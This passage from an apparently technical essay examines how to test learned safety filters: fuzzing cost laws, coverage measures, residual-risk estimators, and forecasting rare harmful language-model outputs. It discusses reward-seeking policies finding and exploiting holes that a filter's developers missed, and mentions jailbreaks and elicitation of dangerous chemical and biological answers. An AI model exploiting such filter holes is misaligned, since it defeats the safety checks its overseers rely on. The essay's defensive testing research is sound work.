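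The font library freetype fits the law less well. Each doubling of the computing time added more paths than the one before, and UniFuzz went from 2,895 paths to 13,221. But single-core AFL also sped up on freetype, from 2,538 paths to 8,044, so the parallel design cannot be the main cause. Böhme and Falk saw something similar in another program, libxml2, where the amount of code tested suddenly began to grow faster. Fuzzers may sometimes get past an obstacle and reach a large untested area, and then new discoveries take less computing time for a while.

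The evidence on bugs is also mixed. With 128 core-hours, UniFuzz found 689 unique crashes in one program where single-core AFL found 80, but only 3 in another where AFL found 10. Neither fuzzer found any in five of the 12 programs.

Security researchers who discussed the law with Böhme and Falk objected more generally that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, because a fuzzer with better mutations or feedback can make the bug far easier to reach. In the formula, this raises pᵢ instead of n. If a better fuzzer makes the one-in-10-million fault 1,000 times more likely to appear in each test, the expected number of tests needed to find it drops from 10 million to 10,000. Böhme and Falk agree that better fuzzers are the way to make progress once extra machines stop helping.

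### Learning from failures that are easier to find

If a policy fails with probability ε, random testing needs 1/ε runs on average to find one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early example of a smarter search, Uesato and colleagues (2018) saved time by using earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which fail more often. They trained a network on those failures to predict which situations are dangerous, then tested the final policy in the situations with the highest predicted risk.

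The median number of runs needed to find a failure fell from about 1,000 to 5 in a simulated driving task, and from about 110,000 to 33 for a simulated humanoid robot. In a later account of the work, DeepMind (2019) reports that the search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or might have missed.

The method relies on the final policy failing in situations similar to those where earlier policies failed. This may often be true, but in Road Runner the policy began dying in the corner only later in training. A predictor trained on its early deaths could easily have directed the search away from the corner.

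Later work on rare failures has often aimed to measure how common they are, which requires finding enough of them first. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that random testing would take about 280,000 runs to find 100 failures in a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs.

The paper uses importance sampling to reduce the number of tests needed. The tester picks dangerous cases more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the normal probability of a case x and Q(x) is the tester's probability of picking it, each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x). A failure in a case that the tester picks 100 times as often as normal counts as one-hundredth of a failure.

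This method requires the tester to know roughly where the dangerous cases are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes using a statistical model to explore the possible starting states and identify a failure-prone region. The tester then draws many cases from that region and some from the original distribution, which limits how much any single failure outside the region can distort the estimate.

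In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models solving school math problems. They wrote problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one template about colored balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method first fills the blanks at random, then repeatedly shifts toward the values that appear in failures. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than random sampling for an equally precise estimate.

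The saving was larger when the failures were more systematic. For one model and template, it rose from 3.7 times to 16.4 times when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 answers instead of 4, which removes many random errors. This is encouraging for testing a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same action, because all its errors are repeatable.

But if a round of sampling finds no failures, the method learns nothing and uses the same distribution in the next round. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, so the 156-fold saving is little evidence of how well the method finds faults too rare to show up in the early rounds.

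### What it would take to find a small hole

Suppose one random test in a million would reveal a particular hole in a filter. The table uses the speeds at which Kang and colleagues ran random tests.

| Speed of testing | Tests in 12 hours | Chance of finding the hole in 12 hours | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the walker | 444,764 | 36% | 3.4 days |
| As slow as CARLA | 2,377 | 0.24% | 21 months |

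Random testing is enough in the fast simulator, but in the slow one developers need either many machines or a better search. By Böhme and Falk's second law, 100 machines would cut the time to find this one hole from 21 months to about six days.

The benefit of a guided search is much less certain. In CARLA, MDPFuzz caused 2.3 times as many crashes per test as random testing, and the same improvement would shorten the search to about nine months. A 156-fold improvement would shorten it to four days. However, both figures come from searches that had already found failures and could look for more like them. Tests outside a small, isolated hole may give no sign of it, as with the robot arm's hole between 9.0 and 9.2. A guided search could then do no better than random testing, or even do worse.

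Developers also have to search for unknown holes in a filter, and a policy trained behind it can keep searching after they stop. Suppose the holes are the six faults of very unequal size. The developers run a million random tests and repair every hole they find, without creating new ones. On average, 1.3 holes remain. If the policy then tries a million random actions, it will find an average of 0.3 holes. With ten million tries, it will find 0.9.

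These last figures apply to a policy that explores at random, which is a fair description only of early training. If actions near a hole also earn more reward, training will lead the policy toward it, and the policy may need far fewer tries than the fuzzer did. Ten million tries is also not many, since the Road Runner policy played 16 million frames.

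## Whether coverage shows that a filter has been well tested

When a fuzzer stops finding failures, there may be few left, or it may be searching in the wrong places. To help tell these apart, developers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Code coverage gives very little information about a learned filter, and the substitutes that researchers have proposed mostly measure how varied the tests are. Varied tests are useful, but they do not necessarily find more failures.

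### Lines of code and learned weights

Suppose a programmer had written the robot arm's filter by hand and had put in the hole between 7.2 and 7.4 by mistake:

```
if 7.2 <= speed <= 7.4: pass the action
else if speed > 6:      block the action
else:                   pass the action
```

Tests at speeds of 4.0 and 6.6 run two of the three branches. A coverage report would list the first branch as never run, and a developer who looked at it would probably notice the mistake. Tests cannot find a bug in a line they never run, so such a line is a good place to look next.

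A learned filter with the same hole looks like this:

```
score = network(speed)
if score > 0.5: block the action
else:           pass the action
```

The same two tests now reach 100% code coverage, but the hole is still there, because the network runs the same code on every input and the mistake is in its weights. *TensorFuzz* (2018), an early work on fuzzing neural networks, notes that coverage methods for ordinary programs do not carry over straightforwardly. Code coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that reads the sensors or picks the substitute action.

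### What code coverage predicts in software

Even in ordinary software, running a line does not always expose a bug in it. A line that divides by (speed − 5) fails only when the speed is 5. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested how much this matters by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination.

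Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is automatic, because both totals can only grow during a run. In a harder test, which compared fuzzers with each other, the ranking by code coverage and the ranking by bugs found agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.50.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues (*In Bugs We Trust?*, 2026) suspected that the noise came from the bug counts. They randomly split the programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this for the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and for Magma, a collection of programs into which its developers had reinserted known bugs.

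| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on some programs predicted its bug-finding rank on others better than its bug count did. This makes coverage a good way to choose between fuzzers, at least for C and C++ programs.

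Coverage is a worse guide to when to stop testing. In experiments by Böhme and colleagues, the fuzzers reached most of the code they would ever reach within the first 15 minutes of a 23-hour run. They also cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two-thirds of the run, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

The OSS-Fuzz records also show a general trend that many individual projects don't follow. Shirai and colleagues found that the median coverage across all projects at each session number rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.962. But the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006, so coverage tended to fall over successive sessions in roughly half of them. In mbedtls the correlation was −0.99, because the developers kept adding code while the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed nearly constant. The overall trend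 may partly reflect which projects stayed on the service longest, since only about 100 of the 878 had data for the latest sessions in the calculation.

Shirai and colleagues then compared sessions that found a bug with sessions that did not:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

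After the first few weeks, 2.19% of sessions typically find a bug. At that overall rate, these figures imply that a bug is found in about 5.3% of sessions where coverage rises, 3.3% where it falls and 0.7% where it stays the same. So sessions find bugs more often when coverage changes in either direction. Coverage probably falls because developers have added a lot of code, which brings new bugs, and this could also explain some of the rises. For a filter that nobody has changed since the last test, these figures are therefore weak evidence that higher coverage would lead to more discoveries.

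### Counting neurons

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test / all neurons

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a network has four neurons, and one test activates the first while another activates the second and third, neuron coverage is 75%. Pei and colleagues argued that this measures the thoroughness of a test far better than code coverage does. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure at least differs between networks and leaves room for improvement.

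The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later refinements. Two of the best known use the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains. One divides the range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of the five sections. The other, boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the range, which in this example means below 0 or above 10, on the theory that unusual outputs go with unusual behavior.

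Researchers soon doubted that coverage was related to failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding in its title. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and could even be associated with finding fewer faults.

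There is evidence on the other side from the kind of input a language-model filter has to handle. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, activated clearly different sets of neurons. The paper proposes using this difference to detect jailbreaks as they arrive and to decide which test prompts to run first.

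But jailbreaks are often strange pieces of text, so the neurons may be responding to the strangeness and not to the attack. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two experimentally. They made small changes to ordinary texts, such as typing errors. Some changes altered the language model's answer and some did not. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led it to the wrong answer. They then added each kind of altered text to the original test set and measured how much coverage rose.

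Adding the error-causing texts often raised coverage a lot. For BERT, a model that developers often use to classify text, boundary coverage rose from about 0.50 to as much as 0.70. But harmless typos had nearly the same effect. In models of BERT's type, they raised boundary coverage by 0.193 on average, compared with 0.198 for the changes that caused errors. Over all the measures and models, the error-causing texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so neuron coverage rises mostly because a text is new, whether or not it causes an error.

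The simplest measure could also reach full coverage too early. With a threshold of 0.25, the ordinary texts alone activated 100% of the neurons counted in BERT, even though small changes to those texts could still cause errors. A developer who used this measure would have stopped testing before finding any of those errors. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered the starting coverage to 83%, which shows how much the result depends on a number the tester picks.

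Ren and colleagues found that, among test sets of the same size, neuron coverage was usually higher for the more varied ones. This held in 26 of 33 combinations of coverage measure and model when "varied" meant spread out over the possible texts, and in 30 of 33 when it meant spread evenly over the categories. A developer could therefore use coverage to detect that 10,000 test prompts are mostly rewordings of the same few hundred.

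### Measures that can go down

To avoid arbitrary thresholds, a coverage measure called NLC uses the spread of the neurons' outputs. For a single neuron, this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Kim and colleagues use a simple example to show that more testing can lower this coverage. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

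The inventors of NLC suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests at +5 and −5 come first, NLC keeps all four and ends at 62.5. If they come last, NLC ignores them and ends at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of images 20 times, the lowest result for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell from a value of 100 whether testing is nearly complete or has barely begun.

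Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage measure should never fall when a developer adds tests, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. They also object to judging such measures only by how many faults the tests reveal. A test set of only extreme cases might reveal many faults and still leave ordinary behavior untested. This is a fair defense of using coverage as a checklist, but it also means that a high value does not guarantee that the faults are gone.

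### Counting states and runs

For a policy that acts over many steps, a tester can instead measure how much of the environment the tests have visited. The simplest version divides the possible states into cells and counts the cells that at least one run has entered:

state coverage = cells visited / all cells

This works for a single speed between 0 and 10, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Dividing each of the walker's 15 starting numbers into ten bands gives 10^15 cells, and 12 hours of random testing could reach at most about one in two billion of them.

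MDPFuzz uses its probability density instead of the grid to identify unfamiliar runs. Pang and colleagues, who designed it, reported that this guidance helped find more failures. Mazouni and colleagues tested this claim by comparing MDPFuzz with a simpler version that omits the density and is guided only by reward.

After they repaired the original program, the simpler fuzzer found more failures in three of the four original tasks, and MDPFuzz found more only in the CARLA driving simulator. They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and ran them on seven tasks. The simpler one found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance.

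Speed cannot explain the second result, because every method had the same budget of 5,000 tests. Calculating the density did slow MDPFuzz down, more than doubling its total running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulator is so slow that the extra work hardly matters. Poor settings are also an unlikely explanation, because Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of two of the settings and three values of the third, and none was reliably better.

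One possible reason is that most of the densities were either close to zero or enormous, so the measure could do little more than sort runs into "new" and "not new". A run can also be new without being any closer to a failure. The result is evidence against this particular measure of familiarity, and a better one might help more. Still, both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so guiding the search toward low reward seems to explain most of their advantage.

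### Counting kinds of failure

A developer can also count the kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues did this in their comparison of six methods, using an algorithm to group similar crashes into clusters, once by their starting conditions and once by what happened during the run. If a fuzzer caused 100 crashes, and the robot fell forward in 60 and backward in 40, grouping them by behavior would ideally produce two clusters.

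The table gives the average number of clusters over five runs.

| Method | Walker: starting conditions | Walker: behavior | CARLA: starting conditions | CARLA: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

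MDPFuzz caused the most crashes in CARLA, but they fell into only two clusters of behavior in each of the five runs, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing. Two is probably the lowest number the method can give, because the score that Kang and colleagues use to choose the number of clusters is defined only for two or more. So MDPFuzz may have been causing essentially one kind of crash repeatedly. Mazouni and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the failures from their own CARLA tests. The failures from random testing were widely scattered, while both fuzzers repeatedly found failures in certain groups.

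SeqDivFuzz showed the opposite tradeoff in CARLA, where it found fewer crashes than random testing but more varied ones. On the walker, however, its crashes came from varied starting conditions but fell into only 2.0 clusters of behavior. The study's text describes SeqDivFuzz's score of 8.0 on the walker as variety of behavior, but the results table lists it under starting conditions. Several of these averages also come from runs that differed widely. For example, the standard deviation of SeqDivFuzz's behavior score in CARLA was 57.5% of the average.

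The clusters do seem somewhat related to the causes of the crashes. Kang and colleagues examined four of the walker's crashes in detail. Two from one cluster were forward falls that began when the robot became unsteady at low speed, and two from another were backward falls after it failed to recover its footing. Four crashes is a small sample, and a different clustering method could give different counts.

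Finding six kinds of failure is more useful for repairing a filter than finding hundreds of examples of one kind, because a policy needs only one kind that the developer has missed to get past the filter. But a count of failure clusters has no maximum, so a developer who has found 10.4 kinds on average does not know whether there are 11 in all or 1,000.

### What coverage of a filter could measure

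A filter evaluates a state and an action together, so coverage of states alone doesn't show which actions were tested in those states. A simple alternative is to divide the filter's scores into bands and check that the tests include plenty of cases just below and just above the threshold, where a small error in the score can change the filter's decision. The filter already produces a score for every test, so this check needs no extra measurements.

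Kim, Humbatova and colleagues came closest to testing this idea, using an image classifier. They altered a standard set of test images to move them toward the boundary between two categories without crossing it, then ran the original and altered sets on 101 deliberately damaged versions of the classifier. The altered images exposed 46 of the damaged versions and the original images exposed 44. That difference is too small to show that cases near a boundary are better at exposing damage, though they did no worse.

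Like Boundary Guidance, a measure of coverage around the filter's threshold would miss unsafe actions that the filter confidently scores as safe. A test set could cover that region thoroughly without including any of these actions.

A second possibility is to give each cell a weight according to how often a reward-seeking policy would go there:

weighted coverage = Σ P(policy visits cell c), summed over the cells that the tests have reached

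Suppose a tester divides the screen in Road Runner into 100 cells, and the tests reach all of them except the top right-hand corner. Plain coverage is 99%. Weighted coverage counts each cell by the share of time a policy spends there. If an untrained policy spends 0.1% of its time in that corner, weighted coverage is 99.9%. If the trained policy spends 20% of its time there, waiting for the Coyote, weighted coverage drops to 80%, which draws attention to the missed cell. These percentages are invented. For a real filter, each cell should be a group of state-action pairs.

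The developer needs the weights before the real policy exists. A stand-in policy could supply them, but if it never reaches the corner, the corner gets almost no weight, and the coverage figure looks excellent even if the corner is untested. A tester could reduce this risk by training several stand-ins with different rewards and giving each cell the largest weight it gets from any of them. The weights could then add up to more than 100%, in which case the tester would need to rescale them.

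The size of the cells also matters. If the robot arm's speeds are divided into ten equal bands, a test at 7.8 covers the band from 7 to 8. The filter correctly blocks that test, but the test misses the hole between 7.2 and 7.4. Testing every band of width 0.1 would find this hole, but a filter that takes in a camera image or a conversation has far too many possible inputs to divide this finely.

No published study seems to have tested either measure on a learned safety filter. To do so, researchers could build several filters with known holes, prepare test sets of equal size but different coverage, and record which holes each set reveals. They could then train policies behind the unrepaired filters and record which holes the policies exploit. A useful measure would give higher scores to test sets that had revealed more of the exploited holes. The experiment should also include test sets with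 harmless random changes, as Ren and colleagues did, because otherwise a measure that simply rises with anything new could appear useful.

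## Saturation and the risk that remains after testing

Testing reaches saturation when more tests of the same kind find almost nothing new. A developer who seems to have reached it still needs to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new fault, and how many kinds of fault remain undiscovered. Statisticians can estimate both from the faults that turned up only once or twice. But these estimates apply to inputs generated the same way as the tests, and a policy that trains behind the filter generates its inputs differently.

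### Counting faults the way ecologists count species

An ecologist can catch a sample of the beetles in a forest and estimate how many species the sample missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to software testing, with each test treated as a caught beetle and each class of behavior, such as a kind of fault or a path through the code, as a species.

Classes that have appeared hundreds of times carry almost no information about the missing ones. The rare ones are more useful. Let f₁ be the number of classes that appeared in exactly one test, and f₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. After n tests, the probability that the next test reveals a new class is about

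f₁/n

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If we set aside one of the n tests at random, it counts as a discovery when its class appears in none of the others. This is true of f₁ of the n tests, so the chance of a discovery is f₁/n.

A second formula, called Chao2 after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of classes:

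S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number found so far.

Suppose 10,000 tests of a filter have revealed 40 classes of hole, with 10 classes seen once and 5 seen twice. The discovery probability is 10/10,000, or 0.001, so the tester can expect to run about 1,000 more tests before finding a new class. Chao2 gives an estimated total of 40 + 0.9999 × 100/10, or about 50 classes, so about ten remain undiscovered. Their combined probability is 0.001, so each has, on average, about a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in a given test.

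The estimated total depends heavily on a few rare cases. It would be 65 if only two classes had appeared twice, and 45 if ten had. The discovery probability would be 0.001 in both cases.

Chao2 is also a lower bound rather than a best guess, because any number of extremely rare classes could exist without affecting the counts. A million more classes of hole, each with a probability of one in a trillion, would raise the discovery probability by only one in a million.

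Someone also has to decide which failures belong to the same class. Kang and colleagues' rule for unique crashes treated almost every crash of the walking robot as new. If all 8,026 crashes from random testing are separate classes, f₁/n is simply the crash rate, 1.81%, and it will not fall with more testing. When f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 usually replaces f₁²/(2f₂), and here it gives an estimate of about 32 million kinds of crash. Sorting too coarsely causes the opposite error. If all the crashes fall into two big clusters, f₁ is zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding a new kind of crash.

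A single test can also reveal several classes at once, as when a policy gets several different unsafe actions past the filter in one run. In that case, f₁/n estimates the average number of new classes per test, which can be much higher than the probability that a test finds any. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose 100th test enters a long stretch of new code. The number of singletons, the classes seen exactly once, jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, which are 3 of the 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

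### A day of fuzzing without a crash

Böhme illustrates the formulas with a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. Each path through the code counts as a class.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
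| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The discovery probability had fallen by almost 90%, but a tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery might have thought that AFL was finding new paths faster on the second day.

The estimated total was less reliable. The formula gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

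AFL ran for a week without finding a crash. Böhme argues that the discovery probability is still an upper bound on the risk of a crash, because an input that crashes must belong to a class that AFL has not seen. The bound covers only faults that the oracle can detect.

### What a clean record shows

The tester of a filter may also find no holes at all. In that case f₁ is zero for holes, but this does not mean that the risk is zero. Let p be the probability that one test reveals a hole. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

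p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, because if p were any larger, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula that Böhme cites, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 0.0001. This is an average estimate, not an upper bound, and it assumes that every value of p was equally likely before testing.

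The meaning of the bound depends on what n counts. If the tester tries 3,000 unsafe actions and the filter blocks them all, its false negative rate is probably below 0.1%. If the 3,000 tests are ordinary proposals from the policy, the 0.1% bound applies to the share of all proposals that are unsafe and get through. If only three of those proposals were unsafe, a filter that misses 63% of unsafe actions would still have a 5% chance of blocking all three.

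For independent tests, 3/n is a tighter bound on the risk of a fault than f₁/n whenever f₁ is above 3. It is not a valid bound for AFL, whose inputs are not independent because it builds new ones from earlier discoveries. If it were valid, the bound after a day of testing libjpeg-turbo would be about 0.024 in a million, 30 times lower than f₁/n.

### Ceilings that later give way

If the number of code branches a fuzzer reached approached a ceiling, a tester could stop near it. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) looked for such a ceiling by plotting branches reached against time. Their week-long runs of up to 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs took more than a century of processor time.

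Such curves seem to level off on an ordinary time axis, but 31 of the 32 showed no discernible ceiling on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the time by ten. Many were nearly straight lines, so going from 10 hours to 100 added about as many branches as going from 1 hour to 10. This fits the exponential cost law. A curve that looks flat on an ordinary axis may therefore still rise if testing runs ten times longer.

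Liyanage and colleagues then tested seven estimators of the ceiling on six real programs, this time counting basic blocks, which are short stretches of code whose instructions always run together. The table compares two of the one-day estimates with what the fuzzer AFL++ had reached after a week. The jackknife estimate is about S + f₁.

| Program | Blocks reached in a day | Chao2 estimate | Jackknife estimate | Blocks reached in a week |
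|---|---|---|---|---|
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 2,871 | 3,056 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,004 | 4,584 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 6,439 | 7,204 |
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 15,362 | 22,555 |

By the end of the week, the fuzzer had passed the jackknife estimate in all six programs and the Chao2 estimate in five. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators had predicted after a day that there was nothing left to find. (jsoncpp was also the one program with a visible ceiling in the larger experiment. Here the fuzzer started from a single seed, which may explain why it took longer to level off.)

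The estimators did better on five small programs where the fuzzer could reach its maximum coverage. The jackknife estimate came within about 3% of that maximum when the fuzzer had done between a hundredth and a tenth of the testing needed to reach it. If reaching maximum coverage takes 30 days, the estimate becomes accurate after about three days. But a tester who does not know the maximum cannot tell whether testing has reached that stage. On two of the small programs, coverage did not change while the number of tests grew at least tenfold, and then it rose again.

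A likely reason for the false ceilings is that programs contain very many classes, most of them extremely rare. The holes in a filter could have a similar distribution.

### When the search changes its own odds

The formulas assume that each class keeps the same probability throughout the test. A fuzzer that learns from its results breaks this assumption, and the resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias.

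For example, the robot arm's filter has a hole between 7.2 and 7.4. If the fuzzer runs 1,000 tests from a speed of 4.0, which is too far away to reach the hole, 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But once the fuzzer adds 5.8 to its pool, each test from that seed has a 5% chance of landing in the hole.

Something similar happened with libjpeg-turbo. Shortly before six hours, AFL seemed to be approaching a ceiling of about 3,000 paths, then suddenly found many more. It had probably generated an input that reached a new part of the program, then built later inputs from that one.

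Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers that do not learn from their results substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that do. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches the acceptable level may have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. They also proposed two new kinds of estimator that account for this adaptive bias.

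This error makes f₁/n too low, whereas Lee and Böhme describe a case where f₁/n is too high because one test reveals many linked classes. A tester who uses f₁/n with an adaptive fuzzer could have both errors at once and would not know which was larger.

Ecologists face adaptive bias too, for example when they find a rare plant and search the surrounding area more closely. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing one of their corrections, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It gives each find a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the search would have included it, so a find that had a 10% chance of inclusion counts as ten. Testers rarely know π for a complicated fuzzer. But fuzzing has an advantage over a field survey, because the tester can predict the next hour's discoveries, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust.

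A simpler remedy is to separate searching from measuring. The developer can let the fuzzer adapt for as long as it is useful, then fix its seeds and settings and run a fresh set of independent tests. Probabilities are constant across these new tests, so the developer can use f₁/n and 3/n. The resulting bound applies only to the fixed process that generated them.

Adaptive bias does not explain all the false ceilings. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated tests by drawing repeatedly from the frequencies they had recorded for each program. These frequencies stayed fixed, so the simulations had no adaptive bias, but the early estimates of the ceiling were still too low.

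### Waiting until singletons equal doubletons

Böhme expects adaptive bias to fade as discoveries slow, because the fuzzer adds fewer new seeds to its pool. To judge when it has faded enough, Liyanage proposed in a 2023 doctoral thesis that testers wait until f₁ equals f₂. From then on, the number of classes still missing should be no larger than f₁.

This works if all classes are equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and each test reveals one of them at random. After 2,000 tests, the expected counts are 271 classes seen once, 271 seen twice and 135 not seen at all. Chao2 also gives the correct total of 1,000.

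If there are another 1,000 classes, each with a probability of one in a billion, 2,000 tests will almost certainly find none of them, so f₁ and f₂ will both still be about 271. Chao2 will still give a total of about 1,000, even though 1,135 classes are now unseen. The rule would fail in the same way for a filter with many common holes and many extremely rare ones.

How well the rule works in practice depends on how often real programs look like this. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test it. The paper is a registered report, which researchers write before running the experiments, so it contains no results.

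One experiment will run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback on the same real programs. If the rule is right, the two versions should give similar estimates of the ceiling by the time f₁ equals f₂. Attanayake and colleagues will also measure adaptive bias directly, as

[S_G(n + 1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n + 1) − S_B(n)]

where S_G(n) and S_B(n) are the numbers of classes found after n tests with and without feedback. If test number 1,001 finds 0.05 new classes on average with feedback and 0.02 without it, the bias is 0.03. They note that this quantity may not fall steadily and could rise again later.

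The two versions could give similar estimates that are both wrong, so the other experiment uses ten artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. Each program will run 30 times, for at least a week each time.

*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests another possible improvement by fitting six kinds of probability distribution to the discoveries in seven programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, in which a few classes are very common and a great many are rare, fitted best, but its estimates of the ceiling were no more accurate than those from formulas that assume no particular distribution. A distribution can fit the observed classes well without showing how many classes remain unobserved.

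Attanayake and colleagues also write that existing estimators often overestimate the ceiling, whereas Liyanage and colleagues mostly found underestimates. The same estimator can make both errors on one program. After 15 minutes of fuzzing jasper, Chao2 predicted 11,213 blocks, more than twice what the fuzzer reached in a week, but after a day its prediction was too low.

### Forecasting from near misses

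If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would allow up to 300 failures in 100,000 uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of tests by measuring how close each one came to failing.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a model that refuses once might still give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Jones and colleagues measure p for every test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. They then extend the line to make forecasts for queries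 rarer than any in the test.

If the line holds, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. The worst query in the test succeeds less than 2% of the time, so trying each query once might well produce no failures. Even so, the forecast risk at 100,000 queries is serious.

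Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

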